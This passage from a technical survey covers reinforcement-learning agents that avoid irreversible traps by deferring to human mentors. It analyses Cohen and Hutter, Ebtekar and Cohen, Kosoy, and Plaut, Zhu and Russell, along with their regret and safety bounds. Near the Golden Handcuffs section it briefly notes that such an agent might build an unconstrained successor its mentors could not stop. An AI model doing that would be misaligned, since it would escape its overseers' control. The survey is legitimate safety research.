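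Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned to stay near dispensers while the mentor wandered. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

One early fall among the 20 runs would have lowered the average reward per step by about 1.5, and the other 19 runs, at 0.75 or less each, couldn't have made up for it. So Mentee presumably avoided the traps in all or nearly all runs. But even with a 14 per cent risk of falling in each run, all 20 would avoid the traps about 5 per cent of the time. The comparison was also uneven because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were, so it demonstrates the value of that knowledge more than the value of Mentee's rule for deferring.

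### Pessimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger from the agent's own pursuit of reward, which Mentee leaves open. Its agent considers possible worlds in order of probability, stopping once their total probability exceeds a threshold set by its level of pessimism, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. If three worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent that is 85 per cent pessimistic considers the first two, and one that is 95 per cent pessimistic considers all three. If a plan leads to disaster in the third world, only the second agent will avoid it.

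Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it too relies on a mentor, and defers when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent matches the mentor in the limit and asks for help less and less often. They also prove a safety result that Mentee lacks. For a suitable set of world models and enough pessimism, the agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers can't specify that event.

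### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a great deal to lose, which is where the name comes from. The agent maximises expected reward under this prior, except in two situations:

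- If the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for one step.
- At random times, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer run, so that the agent can learn from it.

The first rule makes the agent sensitive to small risks. If a plan has probability *q* of earning −*L* per step forever and otherwise earns at most 1 per step, its value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. With *L* = 999, the mentor has to take over once every available plan has a *q* of at least 0.2 per cent.

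For the second rule, the chance of starting a mentor run at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and the run lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The mentor's share of the work approaches zero, but slowly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the schedule works out roughly as follows:

| Step | Chance of starting a run | Length of run | Mentor's share of steps at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 115 | 93% |
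| 1 million | 0.01 | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 461 | 4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over *T* steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than *T*^(2/3). The comparison is again with what the mentor could do from the agent's position. Cohen and Hutter's result has no such rate.

The safety result covers events that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's latest action. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event. If *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *C* is a constant, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never triggers that event before a mentor has.

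The proof is almost the Try Everything argument in reverse. As long as the event hasn't happened, the agent can't rule out a world that matches everything so far but gives a reward of −*L* forever once the event occurs. This possibility holds the agent back, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent makes one more attempt because it might lead to very high reward. The world with the −*L* reward has less weight in the prior if the event takes longer to describe, so *L* has to double for each additional bit.

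This can be expensive. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

*L*/(1 − γ) · ln(1/*w*)

where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. With γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 6,900 × *L*. To cover an event with a 40-bit description, *L* must be at least 1.1 trillion even if *C* is 0, and the bound is then about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. The agent may defer much less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

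### What the mentors have to guarantee

The agent's safety depends on the assumption that the mentors never cause the bad event. If a mentor does cause it, the agent is no longer certain to avoid it. If mentors cause it often enough, the agent may come to treat it as normal. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how realistic the assumption is, because a mentor has to act in a situation that others have helped create. For example, a careful driver may take over a robot that is already rolling towards the stairs.

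The event also has to be visible by the time the agent acts. A robot's choice to go down the stairs meets this condition. But if the robot slips while sweeping the landing, which its mentors have often done safely, the fall shows up only in the next observation. The theorem then ensures that a mentor takes over at the foot of the stairs, which is too late if nobody can get the robot back up.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge further limitations. No program can run the agent exactly, and they report no experiments with an approximation. The agent avoids new things, good or bad, so it can't achieve any simply described result that none of its mentors could achieve. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

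## Learning from a mentor who avoids traps

The guarantees for Mentee and for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent still hold after the agent falls into a trap, because they start from the agent's own position. Kosoy instead counts regret from the start of the run, as the UCRL2 bound does, but doesn't assume that the agent can always return. In Kosoy's approach, delegative reinforcement learning, nobody resets the agent either, but it can hand any decision to a mentor.

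### Sane mentors

At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor takes an action, which affects the world exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the action and the next state.

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- The mentor takes some action that is optimal in the long run with probability above ε.

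A sane mentor also refuses the shortcut with a 1 per cent chance of falling down the stairs, because taking it counts as entering a trap.

A sane mentor can still be bad at the job. Suppose the office robot's mentor chooses at random among the available moves except the one down the stairs. In the hall, he makes the right move, to the mailroom, a third of the time, so he is sane for any ε below 1/3. But he spends only 2/7 of his time in the mailroom, so a robot that always delegated would earn about 0.29 per step when it could earn 1. Kosoy's agent can outperform such a mentor because it learns which of his moves is best.

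### When the agent delegates

The agent starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one specifies where every action leads and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent knows the rewards. One of the hypotheses has to be true, and the mentor has to be sane under all of them.

The algorithm divides the run into intervals of *m* steps and works as follows:

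1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up an action that is optimal under this hypothesis and that the mentor would take with probability above ε.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis that is still live. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
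4. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when no action passes.

The check does not require knowing where the traps are. As long as the true hypothesis remains under consideration, every action that passes the check is one the real mentor sometimes takes, and a sane mentor takes only safe actions.

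In the example with two worlds and one choice, a sane mentor always takes *a* in World 1 and *b* in World 2. Suppose the agent draws World 1 and so wants to take *a*. The mentor would never take *a* in World 2, so the agent delegates. If the mentor takes *a*, the agent can rule out World 2 and never needs help again. One delegation is enough to identify the world, and the agent loses no reward by delegating.

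An agent learns more slowly from a less decisive mentor. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, an action *c* is best and the mentor takes it one time in ten. Under the second, *c* leads to a trap and the mentor never takes it. If the mentor takes *c* even once, it must be safe. Each time the mentor does something else, the odds that *c* is safe fall by a tenth. With η = 0.01, the agent has to watch the mentor avoid *c* 44 times before discarding the first hypothesis.

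Kosoy proves that each delegation gives the agent information of at least the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty over *N* hypotheses is ln *N*, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln *N*/(ηε). For 10 hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 2,300 times the constant.

Because of the threshold η, the agent will risk an action that is a trap under a hypothesis it has discarded as improbable. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1), or 9 per cent in this example. The guarantee therefore limits the expected loss from traps but doesn't rule out falling into one.

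### How the proof does without a diameter

The proof for UCRL2 uses the diameter to bound how much the values of two states can differ, but a world with traps has no such bound. Kosoy avoids this problem by showing that, while the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, neither the agent nor the mentor takes an action that lowers the expected long-run value, so the agent can make up for any remaining mistakes.

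The loss from such mistakes depends on a number τ. Let *V*(*s*, γ) be the highest discounted reward attainable from state *s*, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. Then τ is the fastest rate at which *V* changes with γ in any state, for discount factors between the one in use and 1. In the robot's building, *V* is 1 in the mailroom, γ in the hall, γ² at the dock and 0 at the foot of the stairs. *V* changes fastest at the dock, at a rate of at most 2, so τ is 2. It is finite even though the diameter is infinite, because a hopeless state has the same value at every discount factor.

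If the agent avoids traps, its position at the end of an interval costs it at most about 2τ in later rewards compared with where the best policy would have taken it. With *A* actions, and with τ averaged over the hypotheses, the normalised regret, also between 0 and 1, is on average over the hypotheses at most a constant times

η*N* + τ/*m* + √( (1 − γ) · *m* · ln *N* / η ) + (1 − γ) · *m* · ln *N* · (1/ε + *A*) / η²

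The terms cover, in order, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, the loss from bad positions at the ends of intervals, the reward lost while learning which hypothesis is true, and the effect of delegating to a mentor who may choose poorly. A smaller η reduces the first term and longer intervals reduce the second, but both changes increase the last two. The best compromise has η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *m* grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which makes every term shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4).

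A discount factor close to 1 means a long horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on normalised regret falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The fraction of steps delegated to the mentor therefore falls to about a thousandth of what it was. However, the designer must choose η and *m* in advance for a particular horizon, so an agent tuned for a million steps has no guarantee over a billion.

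### The price of a longer list

The rates look good, but the constants don't. For each hypothesis that might be true, Kosoy bounds the normalised regret by

*C* · ( *N*⁶ · ln *N* · (1/ε + *A*) · (τ + 1) )^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where *C* is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. With 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, two actions and τ = 1, the long factor is about 86. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, a horizon of 100 million steps, the bound is 0.86 × *C*. No agent can have a normalised regret above 1, so the bound says very little even if *C* is 1, and nothing if *C* is 1.2.

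| Hypotheses | Factor in front of (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Horizon at which the bound reaches 0.1 × *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.1 × 10⁷ steps |
| 10 | 86 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps |
| 100 | 3,242 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ steps |

The bound on delegations has the same weakness. In the example with 10 hypotheses, it limits the probability of more than *K* delegations to *C* × (0.86 + 38,000/*K*), which stays above 0.86 × *C* however large *K* is.

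These figures describe the proof more than the algorithm. With two hypotheses that differ as sharply as the two worlds, the agent delegates once and has no regret at all, while the table asks for 11 million steps. Still, 100 hypotheses is a very short list for a real environment. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts about a building already give 1,024. Plaut and colleagues object that the agent has to keep an exact probability for every hypothesis, which is intractable unless the list is short. (They also write that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the published bound doesn't contain the number of states.)

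### Asking what would happen

A mentor can also help without choosing actions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner specify a policy and request a rollout, a record of what happens when somebody follows that policy. The learner requests rollouts only when it needs them. For a large class of MDPs with irreversible moves, its "active regret" over *T* steps grows as √*T*, the same rate as for UCRL2, and the rollouts contain only on the order of log *T* transitions. In small grid worlds, their algorithm did better than R-MAX and UCRL.

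The robot learns from the rollout that its plan ends in a fall down the stairs, so nobody has to know the right plan. But the helper has to produce the rollout. If he does so by following the plan in the real building, he falls instead of the robot, so the method best suits cases where he has a good simulator or can foresee the result.

The guarantee also weakens as the traps get worse. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in an earlier paper on mentors, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, that the bounds contain a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to time.

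### When no situation occurs twice

Kosoy and Maillard et al. both assume finitely many states. If there are few enough states, an agent could ask its mentor about each one once and remember the answers. The office robot would need to ask four questions. A car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so it has to decide whether advice it received in one situation applies to another.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study this problem for an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe. In each state, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over a run is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only by asking the mentor.

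Ordinary learning guarantees are too weak here because they concern the average loss per step. Suppose an agent's average risk over *T* steps is 1/√*T*, which does approach zero. Over a million steps, that is a risk of 0.001 at each one, and the chance of surviving them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The *total* extra risk has to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. An agent can achieve this only if it knows how long the run will be and is more careful from the start of a longer one. (If the length is unknown, a standard trick is to plan for a short run and then repeatedly double it.)

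### Local generalization

The assumption that lets the agent reuse advice is called local generalization. Let π(*s*) be the mentor's action in state *s*, and let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe there. For any two states *s* and *s′*,

| μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s′*)) | ≤ *L* · *d*(*s*, *s′*)

where *d* is the distance between the states and *L* is a constant. Suppose the mentor told the robot to turn left at one point in a corridor, and the robot is now 10 cm further on. If *L* is 0.5 per metre, turning left again is at most 0.05 riskier than whatever the mentor would do at the new point.

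SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule compares the safety of two different places, while local generalization compares two actions in the same place. Under local generalization, a new place can therefore be far more dangerous than the one where the mentor gave advice, as long as that advice is still nearly as good as any the mentor would give in the new place. The agent also doesn't need to know *L*.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even this is not enough if the mentor's policy could be anything. In the worst case, an agent then has to keep asking throughout, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. So they also assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For two actions, a standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination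 of actions. The class "drive on until some point in the corridor, then turn" has a VC dimension of 1.

### Ask if the state is far from earlier answers

The algorithm adds a distance check to an ordinary learner that predicts what the mentor would do. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the mentor's stored answers for the nearest state in which he recommended this same action.
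3. If that state is farther away than a radius ρ, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At a few steps chosen at random, it also asks the mentor in order to train the learner.

In step 2, the robot counts only answers that recommended the action it wants to take. If it wants to drive on and the mentor told it to turn when it was a centimetre from where it is now, it still asks him unless he has also told it to drive on somewhere nearby.

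Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee for this algorithm in three steps. Each step is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction turns a learner that is given the right answer after every prediction into one that needs fewer answers. Over *T* steps, the new learner asks for the answer about *k* times, at random, and ignores everything in between. It makes at most *T*/*k* times as many mistakes as the original would make in *k* steps. For example, with a million steps and about 32,000 questions, if the original makes 11 mistakes in 32,000 steps, the new learner makes at most about 350 in the whole run.

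The second reduction adds the distance check, which limits the harm from each mistake. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor has recommended the same action in a situation within distance ρ of the current one, so the action is at most *L*ρ riskier than the mentor's own choice. With *L* = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the 350 mistakes add at most 0.35 to the total risk. That is still a lot, but the bound falls if the agent plans for a longer run. With 10¹² steps, a billion random questions and ρ = 10⁻⁶, a similar calculation gives about 0.02.

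### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

The last reduction shows that any algorithm that meets this safety standard in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without modification. This is surprising because an agent can easily avoid disaster without doing anything useful.

The guarantee holds for any definition of "catastrophe" whose probabilities satisfy local generalization, because the agent never sees those probabilities and so they can't affect what it does. Plaut and colleagues choose the probabilities so that "avoiding catastrophe" at a given step means landing in a particular set of states, such as the mailroom. An agent that is nearly as good as its mentor at landing in *every* set of states must have nearly the same probability as the mentor of being in any given set. If these probabilities differ by at most 0.03 at every step, the expected reward from being in those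 states differs by at most 0.03 per step, or 30,000 over a million steps.

The regret has two parts. The first is the difference between the mentor's rewards in the states he would have reached and his rewards in the states the agent reached. The second is the difference between the mentor's actions and the agent's, both judged in the agent's states. Guarantees that start from the agent's position, such as Mentee's, leave out the first part. With both parts included, if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret over 1,000 steps is 999.

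The final theorem covers MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible moves. If *n* numbers describe a state, both the regret and the expected number of questions grow roughly as

*T*^( (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) )

Both therefore approach zero per step. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the agent can recover from every mistake. An agent that can ask for help achieves this exponent without needing to be able to recover from every mistake.

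Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best policy. The agent learns only from what the mentor does and never from rewards, so it has no way to improve on him under the theorem. If he drives down the stairs, the robot can follow him and have no regret. If he has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step, he has a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a million steps, and so does an agent that matches him. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor because it starts with a list of possible worlds and knows the rewards in each.

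### How many questions

The exponent is close to 1 unless *n* is small. For a run of a million steps, the formula gives the following figures, before constants and with distances scaled so that the whole state space is about one unit across:

| Numbers describing a state | Questions in a million steps | Radius ρ | Length of run at which the agent asks at 1 step in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.001 | 10⁴ |
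| 2 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.1 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 10²² |

When ten numbers describe the state, the agent asks the mentor at more than half of all steps. At a thousand decisions per second, a run of 10²² steps would last about 300 billion years. If the state were an image of 1,000 pixels, the agent would ask about 993,000 times in a million steps.

The distance check requires many questions because the agent needs answers from across the state space. Along a line one unit long, at most about 1,000 points can be more than 0.001 apart, so the agent soon runs out of unfamiliar places. In ten dimensions, the algorithm uses a radius almost 300 times as large, but the limit is still about 285,000 points. The agent asks its remaining questions at random to train the learner.

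The regret bound is weaker still, because it contains extra factors for *L* and for how hard the mentor's policy is to learn. In a favourable case, with *L* = 1 and a VC dimension of 1, these factors come to about 15 for a million steps. The bound is then about 470,000 for states described by one number and about 1.5 million for states described by two. The second figure is more than an agent could lose by earning no reward.

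Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The learner in their worked-out version also keeps a weight for every policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 3, their formula allows up to 7 × 10²² policies on this list. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would greatly reduce the number of questions, since it currently has to learn everything by asking.

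### What replaces the way back

None of these agents has to be able to return to any earlier state. Each needs a mentor who is always available, answers before the agent has to act, and acts safely. Plaut and colleagues' agent also needs a distance measure it can use to recognize unfamiliar situations.

They defend relying on a mentor by arguing that many high-stakes systems already work alongside people. A human surgeon could oversee an AI surgeon and take over in difficult cases, and a self-driving car could have a backup driver. They accept that developers can train agents in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after deployment.

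This is a reasonable defence of having a mentor, but a weaker defence of having one who answers this many questions. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second, so a million steps take about 28 hours. Even with one number per state, the backup driver gets a question every three seconds on average and has to answer each one within a tenth of a second, which takes about as much attention as driving. The actual number of questions could be far lower, as with Kosoy's bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

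Kosoy's requirement that the mentor never take an unsafe action also rules out small risks that turn out well. Suppose the mentor once takes the short cut, which has a 1 per cent chance of a fall, and doesn't fall. Under the true hypothesis, a sane mentor would never have done this, so the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of zero. It may then treat the short cut as safe and use it every day, which would make an eventual fall almost certain.

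Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence, citing work in psychology and education. They prefer it because it requires only distances between situations, whereas Kosoy's agent requires a probability for every possible world. They also show that without some such assumption, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe while asking the mentor few questions, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

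They use an example from medicine to answer the objection that a tiny difference can matter a great deal. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two spots aren't really similar, and a good description of the patient would place them far apart.

The final theorem relies heavily on this answer, because it applies local generalization to where actions lead as well as to how risky they are. Suppose the mentor drives straight on until he is a metre from the stairs, and then turns. He acts differently at two points a millimetre apart, on either side of that spot. At the point nearer the stairs, driving on for one more step may be no more dangerous than turning, which would satisfy the condition on risk. But the two actions lead to different places, so the condition on where actions lead fails unless the description of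 the state puts a gap between the two points. A description with gaps wherever the mentor switches actions already contains much of what the agent is supposed to learn from him.

The agent needs only a way to measure how far its present state is from the nearest relevant answer, which Plaut and colleagues consider more tractable than constructing this description. They acknowledge that this still amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one is a major open problem. If the detector wrongly classifies the top of the stairs as familiar, the robot won't ask the mentor for help.

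The theorem has another condition if the complexity of the mentor's policy is measured by its VC dimension. The agent's next state must be random enough that no small region is much more likely than it would be under some fixed distribution. A robot that always lands exactly where its action sends it can violate this condition when there are infinitely many places to land. The theorem then needs a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for the class "drive on until some point, then turn" if that point can be anywhere along the corridor. SafeMDP needed moves without any randomness, but such moves make the problem harder here.

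Plaut and colleagues also recognise that a mentor may not always be available. They suggest that an agent could instead learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning, though their model doesn't yet allow for this.
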